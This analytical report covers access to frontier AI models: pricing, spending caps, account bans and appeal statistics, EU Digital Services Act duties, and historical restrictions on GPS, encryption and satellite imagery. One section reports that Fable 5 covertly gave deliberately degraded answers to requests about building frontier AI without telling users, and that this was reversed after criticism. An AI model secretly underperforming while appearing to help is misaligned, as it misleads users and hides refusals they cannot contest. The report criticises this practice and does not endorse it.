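### What a small buyer can afford

New customers of Anthropic's API may start with a spending limit of $500 a month, which is a plausible budget for a small firm trying out a model. That would have paid for one of the assumed tasks at the April price and pays for five at the November price. A university research group with a hypothetical budget of $20,000 a year could have run 48 such tasks a year at the April price and could run 224 at the November price. The whole Bun project would still take more than four years of that budget.

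The comparison looks different for a company that would otherwise pay engineers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's estimate that the translation would have taken a small team of engineers a full year. If that team were three engineers at $200,000 each, it would cost $600,000, well above the token bill even at the April price. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his estimate may favor the model. The token bill also leaves out his own time. Still, the price would hardly have stopped a company that could afford the engineers.

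Willison notes that Anthropic's staff don't have to pay for their tokens. The company still pays for the chips, but it runs the model in its own products at cost, while competitors pay the list price or a negotiated one. It keeps this advantage even when the model is on sale to everybody, so a log of restrictions would not show it.

### Limits outside the price list

A buyer with enough money can still face other limits. The table combines Anthropic's *Rate limits*, *Claude Fable models on your plan*, *Service tiers* and plan comparison.

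| Limit | Terms | Can a buyer pay to remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly API spending | Caps of $500, $1,000 or $200,000; no cap on custom terms | Not directly; Anthropic assigns the tier |
| Speed | On the lowest standard tier, Fable can process a quarter as many tokens per minute as Opus 5.5 | Not directly; same tiers |
| Fable in subscriptions | None on the free plan; extra charge on Pro; up to half the weekly allowance on Max and Ultra | Yes |
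| Claude Security, the code-scanning product that runs on Mythos 5.2 | Enterprise plans only | Yes |
| Priority Tier, which puts a customer's requests ahead of others | Older models only, for customers with an existing commitment | No, Anthropic no longer sells it |

The spending caps can matter more than the price. A customer with the $1,000 cap would need over seven years to finish the Bun project at November prices. Under an October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Rate limits*, customers could reach higher tiers by buying between $5 and $400 of credit. According to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, no deposit or purchase now moves a customer up. Anthropic decides whether to move customers up based on their account's history and standing, though they can request a higher limit once they use half of their current one.

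This change makes sense because anyone with a stolen credit card can pay a deposit. But it also replaced a small published price with the provider's judgment, so an honest new company with an urgent project now has to ask for what it could previously buy.

Anthropic's Priority Tier, which new customers can't buy, aims for 99.5% uptime even when the service is busy. It doesn't cover any Mythos model or the newest public models, so existing holders' advantage should fade as the older models are retired. Anthropic still refers customers who want committed capacity to its sales team, so a private equivalent may exist.

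The free usage that Anthropic promised to members of Project Glasswing is the clearest case of buyers paying different prices. Anthropic has not said how it divided the credits, but an equal split of the full $100 million among the roughly 50 original organisations would have given each about $2 million, enough for almost five projects the size of Bun's at April prices. A volunteer who maintains open-source software might be unable to use Mythos Preview without the credits, while Apple or JPMorganChase could easily have paid for it.

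The credits mattered less than admission to the programme, because a security company outside Glasswing could not have bought Mythos Preview at any price.

### When computing capacity runs short

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it expected high demand and planned to include the model in paid subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to pay separately to use it. The company said it would make Fable a standard part of subscriptions again once it had enough capacity.

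After a promotion ended on 19 July, customers on Pro plans and standard team seats had to pay extra for Fable. By November, the more expensive Max and Ultra plans and premium team seats included all three Fable models, while Pro subscribers still paid extra.

A chip shortage explains the original limit well, and Fable's lower speed limits suggest it still needs scarce chips. But a company with plenty of chips might reserve its best model for expensive plans to persuade people to upgrade. Anthropic cut Fable's price in November and temporarily offered extra usage. Both increase demand, so the shortage had probably eased by then. If Pro subscribers still have to pay extra when capacity is plentiful, the limit is better described as a sales strategy than rationing.

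### Does restriction protect profits?

A sceptic could explain the whole pattern commercially. A developer with a much better model can charge a few large customers a high price for it. Rivals will copy the model if they can, and competition from the copies will push the price down. Vetting users and blocking distillation delay the copying, so the developer keeps its profit margin for longer, whatever safety reasons it gives for these measures.

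The first two months of Mythos best fit the explanation that developers try to earn as much as possible from early users, because the model was restricted and cost five times as much as Opus 4.6. But a larger model also costs more to run, and outsiders don't know how much of the price difference was profit. The free credits also fit poorly with this explanation.

Defenders of Anthropic can reply that prices have since fallen by two-thirds and that buyers can choose other sellers. In November, Fable 5.2 cost 20% less per token than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while Meta's Muse Wonder cost half as much as Fable, according to Franzen. A company that could dictate prices would have had little reason to cut them.

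This reply is only partly convincing. A lower price doesn't mean the margin fell, because costs may have fallen faster. If Mythos Preview cost $10 per million input tokens to run and Mythos 5.2 costs $2 (invented figures), Anthropic's margin rose from 60% to 75% of the price while customers paid less. Competition also matters mainly for ordinary work, because OpenAI and Google vet users of their most permissive cyber tools too.

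The equal prices of Mythos and Fable are better evidence against the sceptic. Vetted customers need abilities that Fable refuses to provide and have few other places to get them, so many would presumably pay more for Mythos. Anthropic isn't using the restriction to raise the list price, though it might still benefit in other ways, such as closer relationships with large customers.

Price is also a poor defence against copying. If each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba used 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the total would cost about $23 million at Mythos's April price and $7 million at its November price. Alibaba could afford either. Anthropic relies on safeguards instead, and strengthened its protection against distillation in the same release that cut prices, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Despite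 the price cut, those safeguards may protect future profits as well as safety.

### A duty to treat customers equally

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, whose study is summarised in Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, argue that the market for the most advanced models may become extremely concentrated because training needs so much computing power and data. They say that as AI comes to resemble an essential service such as electricity, governments will need non-discrimination rules to stop private monopolies from arbitrarily deciding who gets access. They also recommend that governments scrutinise developers that expand into neighbouring markets, where they may sell models to their own competitors.

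An electricity company can charge a factory and a house different rates, but it normally can't refuse to supply a shop because it dislikes the owner. A similar rule for AI could require a provider to publish its terms, apply them equally to similar customers and give a reason for any refusal. The provider could still vet customers and refuse exploit-writing tools to someone who can't show a legitimate use for them, as long as it applied the same test to its business partners. The rule would make it harder for a provider to cut off a company just because a competitor had bought that company.

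Requiring equal prices is riskier than requiring equal treatment of applications, because it can shut out poorer users. Suppose ten banks would each pay $100 for a service, ten universities would each pay $20, and serving any of them costs $10. A seller that can set separate prices serves all twenty. If it must choose one price, it earns $900 in profit at $100 and only $200 at $20, so it chooses $100 and the universities lose access. In this example, price discrimination in the form of discounts for poorer users gives more organizations access.

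Korinek and Vipra's argument is strongest when a service has only one provider, or a few with the same restrictions. Several companies now sell strong general-purpose models at comparable prices, so a duty covering all AI services would be hard to justify by this argument alone. The argument is stronger for tools that write exploits, because a firm that one provider rejects may have no adequate alternative.

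### When price is evidence of control

A high price by itself is weak evidence of control, especially if everyone pays the same, rivals sell something similar and the price falls over time. The price of Fable 5.2 fits this description. It keeps some buyers from doing large jobs, but it gives Anthropic little power to choose which buyers are affected.

Price is strong evidence of control when the seller can choose what each customer pays. Suppose two security firms compete for the same contracts, and each needs a model that only one developer sells. Each runs 1,000 of the assumed tasks a month. One pays the November list price of $89,200, while the other gets the model free because it has promised not to use rival models. If both firms cost the same to serve, the developer is using its price to decide which one can bid lower. The promise matters as much as the discount, because it also takes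 a customer away from anyone who might build a substitute.

Contracts with negotiated prices are private, and they can exist even when the list price is the same for everyone. A log should record the published price with its date and mark negotiated prices as unknown. If a contract becomes public, the most useful details are what similar customers paid and what they had to promise in return.

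## Account bans, unannounced downgrades and the right of appeal

A customer who can pay and has passed every identity check can still lose access if the provider decides they broke a rule. Any service that criminals also use needs bans. But a ban is harder for outsiders to see than a price or a country list, because often only the provider and the banned user know about it.

### One case, from flag to appeal

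Marta, an invented freelance journalist, is writing about romance scams. She asks a chatbot for twenty realistic messages that a scammer might send, so that her readers can recognise them.

Software will probably flag the request before any person sees it. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude. Several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one kind of harm, according to the company's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, and acts on reports from other users, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. Marta's messages look exactly like a scammer's, so a flag would be reasonable.

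Someone should then read the conversation and notice that Marta is a journalist. OpenAI says only that its team "may review" flagged content. The only staff investigation mentioned in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* comes after a user appeals. Marta could therefore lose her account before anyone has read what she wrote. However, Anthropic explained in October that its vetted cyber programme requires human review of automated flags by default.

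A user may get a warning before a ban, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises one. Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break its rules, and they can dispute a warning by email. For API customers, warnings depend on violations across the whole account, so a software company could get one because of what its own customers typed. OpenAI lists warnings among its possible measures and considers how serious a violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before.

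Anthropic may ban a user for repeated violations of its usage policy, a breach of its terms, or opening an account from an unsupported country. Its help page includes no promise to tell the user which of these reasons applied or which conversation caused the ban. OpenAI says only that it "may" notify users with details and reasons.

Anthropic and OpenAI each review appeals against their own decisions. To appeal to Anthropic, Marta has to log in with the banned account and fill out a form. The help page lists no deadline for an answer and includes a warning that replies are slower than normal. To appeal to OpenAI, she would send an email or contact support. OpenAI says it may reassess the case and will restore access if her appeal succeeds.

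While she waits, Marta can still export her data from Anthropic, although the company may limit what she can export depending on the violation. A ban from Google could be a much heavier penalty if it suspended her whole account instead of only blocking the chatbot, because people use Gemini with an ordinary Google account, which often also holds their email and documents.

Some cases also reach the police. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for suspected child abuse material, and OpenAI sent 126,597, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Most of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploaded images against databases of known abuse material, which leaves less room for misunderstanding than judging a conversation. OpenAI also received 794 government requests for user data in those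 six months, including 28 emergency requests. Because governments initiated these requests, they don't show how often OpenAI reports a user like Marta on its own initiative.

### 11.4 million bans

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans. The table combines four editions of its transparency page: *Platform Security* (2025) and the 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*. The number of appeals for late 2025 comes from No AI Lockout, a users' campaign that copied it from Anthropic's page.

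| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between late 2025 and the first half of 2026, and appeals rose about as fast. The share of appeals that succeeded also rose, from 3.3% (about 1,700 bans reversed) to 10.6% (42,000). The totals are consistent with Anthropic having made more mistakes in 2026 or with its reviewers having got better at recognising them.

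The definition has also changed. The 2025 editions describe enforcement of the usage policy, while the 2026 editions add the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. The total therefore counts people banned for living in an unsupported country alongside those banned for writing ransomware. This change can't explain the latest jump, because the new wording already applied to late 2025. Many of the 11.4 million may be throwaway accounts, since a single reseller network can run thousands, but Anthropic does not break the total down by reason.

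The page also doesn't specify whether the appeals concern bans from the same six months. If they do, Anthropic reversed about 0.37% of its bans (42,000 ÷ 11.4 million).

OpenAI's figures for the EU are hard to compare with these because OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. Treating its suspension figure as the number of bans would therefore overestimate how many people lost access.

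### Why few reversals don't prove accuracy

Anthropic only reviews the bans that people appeal, so a reversal rate of 0.37% doesn't show that more than 99% of the bans were correct.

As with identity checks, even an accurate classifier will flag many innocent users, because most users are honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of 10 million accounts seriously break the rules, and that a classifier flags 95% of those accounts and 1% of the others. It flags 95,000 guilty users and 99,000 innocent ones. If human reviewers then clear nine in ten of the innocent users and none of the guilty, 9,900 (about 9%) of the 104,900 users still flagged are innocent.

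Few of those innocent users may appeal. Someone with a free account can simply switch to another chatbot. The next table shows two invented providers that each ban 100,000 accounts:

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful bans | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 800 (8%) | 500 (50%) |
| Wrongly banned users who win | 400 | 400 |
| Rightly banned users who appeal and lose | 2,700 | 2,970 |
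| All appeals per 100 bans | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Bans reversed | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Provider A makes ten times as many mistakes, yet the two providers would publish nearly identical statistics, both close to Anthropic's.

A high reversal rate is just as ambiguous. Automattic's *Report Appeals* shows that the company approved 43% of user appeals on Tumblr, its social network, in the first half of 2025. Tumblr's moderators may make more mistakes than Anthropic's, or its reviewers may be more willing to admit them. Many appeals on Tumblr also concern a single post rather than a whole account.

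A provider could settle the question cheaply by having independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of its bans, including those nobody appealed. In a sample of 1,000 bans, reviewers would find about 100 mistakes at Provider A and about 10 at Provider B. The margin of error for Provider A would be roughly two percentage points either way, small enough to tell the two apart.

### The Fable 5 safeguard that users couldn't see

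Users can appeal a change to their access only if they know about it. For about two days in June 2026, some users of Fable 5 had no way of knowing that their access had changed.

When Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, most of its new safeguards openly passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Fable still answered requests about building frontier AI models itself, such as setting up the first stage of a model's training or designing AI chips, but Anthropic made those answers less useful by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. The original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), gave these examples and stated that the intervention would "not be visible to the user".

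Some later accounts describe the episode differently. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that Anthropic secretly moved distillation requests to Opus 4.8. According to the system card, however, the distillation safeguard was visible, and the hidden safeguard did not switch requests to another model.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said the safeguard was meant to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models with weaker protections. Anthropic also noted in the card that using Claude to develop competing models already violated its terms. The safeguard therefore served a commercial aim as well.

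Even people who usually side with Anthropic reacted fiercely. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the covert limits "secret sabotage" and said they greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried.

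Anthropic announced a reversal the next day and updated the system card on 11 June. In its apps, these requests now get the same visible fallback as the others. According to the revised card, the API stops these requests by default and returns the category of safeguard that caused the refusal.

Anthropic also said it had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one to find its limits, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's admission that hiding the safeguard "was the wrong tradeoff". A spokesperson warned Fortune that users might now see more false positives.

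This was a drawback, but hiding the safeguard did more damage to the people it affected. Suppose a university researcher asks Fable to code a new training method and gets a deliberately poor version. She may conclude that the method doesn't work and abandon it. If she had been notified, she could use another model and tell Anthropic that it had flagged her by mistake. Users can't complain about a safeguard they don't know is there, however often it is wrong. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic, but outsiders had no way to find out how much of that traffic came from honest users.

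Even with visible fallbacks, professional testers couldn't readily tell whether they were getting Fable or a weaker model under the same name, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

Notifying users did not settle whether the rule was fair. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, called the secrecy a serious mistake but said Anthropic had legitimate reasons, partly competitive, to stop others from developing frontier models with Fable. Howard's objection still applies, because a rival who sees the notice can't use the model for this work, while Anthropic's researchers can.

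### What a fair process needs and what EU law requires

Lawyers usually judge a penalty by a few basic elements of fair process. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives online services a duty corresponding to each.

| Element | What the provider should do | Related DSA duty |
|---|---|---|
| Known rule | Publish the rule before enforcing it | Describe possible restrictions in the terms |
| Notice | Tell the user about the restriction | Statement of reasons (Article 17) |
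| Reasons | Name the rule and the conduct that broke it | Statement of reasons (Article 17) |
| Hearing | Let the user respond | Internal complaint system (Article 20) |
| Independent review | Let an outsider check the decision | Out-of-court dispute settlement (Article 21) |
| Proportionate penalty | Match the penalty to the violation | Case-by-case assessment before a suspension |

The hidden Fable safeguard met the first of these only nominally: Anthropic had published the rule, but in a 319-page document. It failed the second, which made the next three impossible to meet.

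These duties don't all apply to every service. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information for their users, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It covers restrictions on a user's profile as well as on content, according to *Obligations for providers of hosting services* by Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission. The duties on complaint systems and outside review apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' content to the public. Mondaq's *Legal steps for suspending user accounts on online platforms* says that platforms suspending a user should consider how serious and frequent the violations were and whether the user acted in good faith.

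A chatbot fits these categories badly. OpenAI's public catalogue of custom chatbots resembles an online platform, while a private conversation doesn't spread anything to the public. Anthropic says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the DSA. OpenAI covers ChatGPT as well as its search function in its report, and says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the complaint system. Marta may therefore have stronger rights if she used ChatGPT than if she used Claude, although the two products do much the same thing.

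Whether Article 17 applies also depends on the reason for the restriction. It applies when the provider objects to "information provided by the recipient of the service" (quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Marta's prompts fit that wording, but a ban based on where a customer lives or who owns the customer's company is harder to fit. Customers whom providers exclude for geopolitical or competitive reasons may therefore have the weakest claim to an explanation.

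Outside review is even harder to get. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, hears disputes about suspended accounts, but only those on Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). A banned ChatGPT user would have to find another certified body willing to take the case.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the DSA's strictest category for search services. The extra duties apply from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. They include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights and elections. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million EU users, and that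 it remains open whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately. They argue that OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a "related system".

The new duties won't give Marta an individual right of appeal, but OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits and give approved researchers data on systemic risks. A pattern of wrongful bans against journalists could plausibly count as such a risk, and researchers could use the data to look for that pattern.

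A legal right also does little for users if the company doesn't respond to them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT content through OpenAI's EU form. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. These reports were about content, not bans, but they show that a company can publish a procedure without making it work.

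### The providers' reply

Providers have two main arguments against owing users more than this. The first is that detailed reasons help attackers. If OpenAI told a scammer which phrase caused the ban, the scammer could avoid that phrase on the next account. The second is that fully explaining each of 11.4 million bans in six months would be expensive, and many of the explanations would go to people running thousands of fake accounts.

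This is a good argument for keeping detection methods secret, but it doesn't justify giving no reason. A provider could name the rule and the date of the conversation without revealing how it found the violation. Telling Marta "fraud, 14 March" would let her explain that she was writing an article, and would tell a real scammer very little. Anthropic's API already names the category when it refuses a request, so the company evidently considers that much safe to disclose. In a few cases, such as an active police investigation, a provider may have good reason to delay giving even these details.

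The other argument is that the user agreed to a contract that allows termination, such as Anthropic's commercial contract with its 30-day exit clause. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a third-party commentary, finds no stated duty to warn users, hear an appeal or give them time to fix the problem before termination.

The contract argument may well succeed in court, at least between businesses. It is a weaker answer to concerns about control, because a contract shows what the provider is allowed to do, while the concern is how much power it has. If Marta can get similar help from three other chatbots, a ban is a nuisance. But Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw a penetration tester's vetted access, and a tester who loses it may find no adequate substitute. The case for giving users reasons and an outside review is stronger when they have fewer substitutes.

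### Signs of political or commercial use

There is no well-documented case of a leading AI developer banning a cluster of critics, journalists or members of one political party, but some bans are politically sensitive. In February 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and to a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). OpenAI described the conduct in a public report, so readers can judge whether it would deserve a ban regardless of who was behind it, although OpenAI chose which cases to publish.

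To detect a hidden pattern, an observer would have to compare similar users. Suppose a provider bans 0.2% of ordinary accounts in six months, but 3% of the journalists who have criticised it (12 of 400). Criticism may not explain this fifteenfold difference, because many of those journalists may write about hacking and fraud, which trigger classifiers. The observer should therefore compare them with journalists who cover the same subjects but haven't criticised the provider. If 11 of 400 journalists in that group also lost their accounts, the subject probably explains the bans, but if only one did, the provider should have to explain the difference.

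Outsiders rarely have such data, so they depend on banned users coming forward and are most likely to hear from those with a large audience. No AI Lockout complains that a public post can sometimes get a platform's attention when the ordinary appeal form does not. If a provider regularly restored accounts only after publicity, that would be a bad sign in itself, because the outcome would depend on users' influence rather than their conduct.

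Penalties used for commercial advantage are easier to spot, because rivals are few and have the resources to complain. The warning sign is that a provider penalizes a rival for conduct it tolerates from ordinary customers. Banning a company that actually used thousands of fake accounts to copy a model is ordinary enforcement, even if the provider also benefits.

Rules applied after the fact are the easiest sign to document. A log entry for a ban should include the dates of the conduct, the rule's first appearance in the provider's terms, and the ban. If the rule is newer than the conduct, the user could not have known about it. The provider may still have a good reason to stop the conduct, since new dangers appear, but a warning would do that without punishing anyone for something that was allowed at the time.

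## How earlier dual-use technologies were restricted, and what followed

Governments restricted access to powerful civilian technology long before AI, and the results of the older cases are known. Satellite navigation, encryption, satellite images and nuclear fuel are dual-use technologies, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The United States was a leading supplier of each when it began restricting access.

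| | GPS | Encryption | Satellite images | Fuel for India's Tarapur plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What users lost | Full accuracy of the free signal | Strong software and source code | Detailed or recent images of some places | Enriched uranium and spare parts |
| Who lost it | All civilians, including Americans | Foreigners | Sometimes every customer, sometimes one country | India |
| Who decided | The Pentagon, later the president | State Department, later Commerce | Congress, government agencies, and companies responding to requests | Congress, the president and the nuclear regulator |
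| Stated reason | Enemies could aim weapons with it | Foreign targets could hide from US intelligence | Enemies could find troops | Nuclear weapons could spread |
| Substitutes | Correction services, later rival systems | Foreign and already published software | Foreign satellites | Fuel from France, later China and Russia |
| How it ended | Switched off in 2000 | Mostly lifted in 2000 | Some limits ended, others continue | US–India nuclear deal, 2005–2008 |

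### GPS Selective Availability

Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver works out how long the signals from at least four satellites took to arrive, converts those times into distances, and uses the distances to calculate its own position. If a satellite's clock is wrong by 100 billionths of a second, the receiver gets its distance from that satellite wrong by about 30 metres.

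From 1990, the US military deliberately added noise to the clock signals from GPS satellites, a feature called Selective Availability. This worsened civilian accuracy from about 20 metres to about 100, according to the satellite-testing company Spirent. Authorised military receivers could remove the error and, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), decrypt a separate, more precise signal.

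The restriction on civilian GPS accuracy soon hindered the forces it was meant to protect. Spirent notes that it was off from August 1990 to July 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. The usual explanation is that American troops had too few military receivers and were using civilian ones.

Civilians also found a way around the restriction. A receiver fixed at a precisely known position can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, correcting an error that another part of the government had introduced.

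The United States stopped degrading GPS signals a few minutes after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May 2000. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, said civilians would get up to ten times the accuracy. The official forecast in *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* was a smaller improvement, from within 100 metres to within 20. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports that one receiver's horizontal error was only 2.8 metres in the first few hours.

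Civilian and commercial demand was one reason the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal for everyone. The military had also learned to deny GPS in a particular area without affecting the rest of the world, as This Day in Tech History's *GPS Gets Less Selective* notes, so it could still stop an enemy from using the signal.

Until 2007, other countries had only the US government's promise that it would not degrade the GPS signal again. That year, the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to do so. Its page *Selective Availability* says this made the 2000 decision permanent and removed a source of uncertainty for civilian users. A commitment to open access is more convincing when the gatekeeper gives up the means of restricting access instead of only promising not to use them.

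Other governments still developed rival systems. The EU approved Galileo in 2002, partly to avoid depending on a system run by the US military, and China completed its global BeiDou network in 2020. Selective Availability can't have prompted all of these systems, because the Soviet Union launched the first GLONASS satellites in 1982, eight years before the degradation began. The EU approved Galileo two years after the degradation ended, which suggests that Europe cared more about who controlled GPS than about its accuracy.

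### Was India denied GPS in the Kargil war?

There is only weak evidence that the United States refused to give India GPS data during India's 1999 war with Pakistan in the Kargil mountains, though the refusal is often given as the reason India built its own navigation system. Ajey Lele, of the Indian defence institute IDSA, found no official information about it in open sources, only a few media references. The trade journal Inside GNSS cites a 2014 Times of India article that said the United States had "reportedly denied India vital satellite information".

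The story also doesn't fit how GPS works. According to ThePrint's *India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years*, India wanted GPS to reveal where the Pakistani army was. But a GPS receiver calculates only its own position, and the satellites have no information about enemy soldiers. In 1999, anyone with a receiver could pick up the degraded civilian signal. India first put GPS in its fighters during that war, according to the headline of Chauhan's *GPS Fixed in Fighter Aircraft for 1st Time in Kargil War*, which presents an Air Force veteran's recollections.

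The US government may have refused something else, such as satellite photographs or access to the military signal. Until someone finds a document from the time, the claim is best described as reported but unconfirmed.

If the refusal did push India to build a substitute, NavIC, it did so slowly. Lele dates the start of development to around 2010 and the first launch to July 2013. ThePrint has since reported that only four of NavIC's 11 satellites could provide positioning, and a receiver normally needs at least four. According to an August 2026 headline in GPS World, NavIC could no longer provide navigation data independently.

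### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, the State Department treated most encryption software as a weapon, so companies needed an arms-export licence to sell it abroad. Officials worried that foreign governments, terrorists and criminals would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence.

The main limit was on key length. An attacker can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. From 1992, companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. The table shows how long trying every key would take at that speed.

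| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, sold a version with 128-bit encryption keys to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. Like Fable and Mythos, the two were versions of one product with different restrictions. The weaker version helped American intelligence but left foreign shoppers and bank customers less protected from thieves. In 1995, a researcher in France broke a message encrypted with the 40-bit version in about eight days, using borrowed computing time.

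Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. In June 1992, he had sent the State Department the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle, according to The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He argued that source code is speech, and that the government was making him ask permission to speak.

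A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999. The majority also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, and that applicants had no firm deadline for a final decision and no right to have a court review it. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) called the ruling's survival "a huge 'if'".

The appeals court in *Bernstein* agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew its opinion. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the lower court, where it continued until 2003, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The withdrawn opinion is not binding, although people often cite *Bernstein* as having established that code is speech. The case probably put pressure on the government to loosen its rules, but software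 companies that were losing foreign sales were pushing for the same change.

The government relaxed its encryption export rules in stages. In late 1996, it moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department and allowed 56-bit exports by companies that promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998, it dropped that condition for 56-bit products and let companies export stronger ones to banks and some other industries. From January 2000, companies could export retail products of any strength to most countries after a technical review, and anyone could publish source code online after notifying the government.

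By then, strong encryption had been available abroad for years. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case without charges. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so PGP's developers later published its code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a working program. Prosecutors could have punished Zimmermann, but they had no way to find and delete every copy, and each copy worked as well as the original on an ordinary computer.

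### Satellite images

American companies need a government licence to operate an imaging satellite. Since the 1990s, these licences have let the government order a company, on national security grounds, to stop taking or selling pictures of an area, a power known as "shutter control". The government is not known to have formally used this power on an American company, but it has achieved the same result by easier means.

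In 1996, Congress openly passed one restriction, the Kyl–Bingaman Amendment, which forbids American companies to sell satellite images of Israel that are more detailed than those "available from commercial sources" abroad. For more than two decades, officials set the limit at 2 metres, so each dot in an image covered a square 2 metres wide and a car filled about two dots. An analyst told NPR (2023) that no such limit protects American territory.

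The amendment included its own test for when to loosen the limit, but officials were slow to apply it. Images from French satellites with a resolution of about half a metre were on sale from 2012. Only in July 2020 did the Commerce Department change the limit to 0.4 metres, at which the same car fills about 50 dots. It had found that foreign companies sold such images "readily and consistently", according to the Office of Space Commerce's *New Limits on Satellite Imaging of Israel*. The change followed a campaign by two archaeologists whose work in the region had suffered under the old limit, as one of them recounts in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant* (Fradley, 2020).

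When the US began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to images of the country from Ikonos, the sharpest commercial satellite at the time. It paid about $1.9 million a month, and the arrangement lasted about two months. Because the agency restricted access by buying the images, journalists and aid groups had no government order to challenge.

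In March 2025, the US government suspended the accounts of an ally, Ukraine, on a portal that gives more than 55 partner countries access to commercial satellite images. The agency in charge told Breaking Defense (2025) that it was following "the Administration's directive on support to Ukraine". American companies could still photograph Ukraine, and other users kept their access. Ukrainian users began to regain access on 12 March, a day after talks with Washington ended a pause in military aid, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine*. The government had suspended access because of a political dispute, and nobody claimed that Ukraine had misused the images.

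The largest restriction began during the war that the United States and Israel started against Iran on 28 February 2026. On 6 March, Planet Labs, an American company with more than 200 satellites, began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf region by four days. It soon extended the delay to two weeks and expanded the area to include all of Iran. Planet and its competitor Vantor both said that no government had ordered their restrictions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

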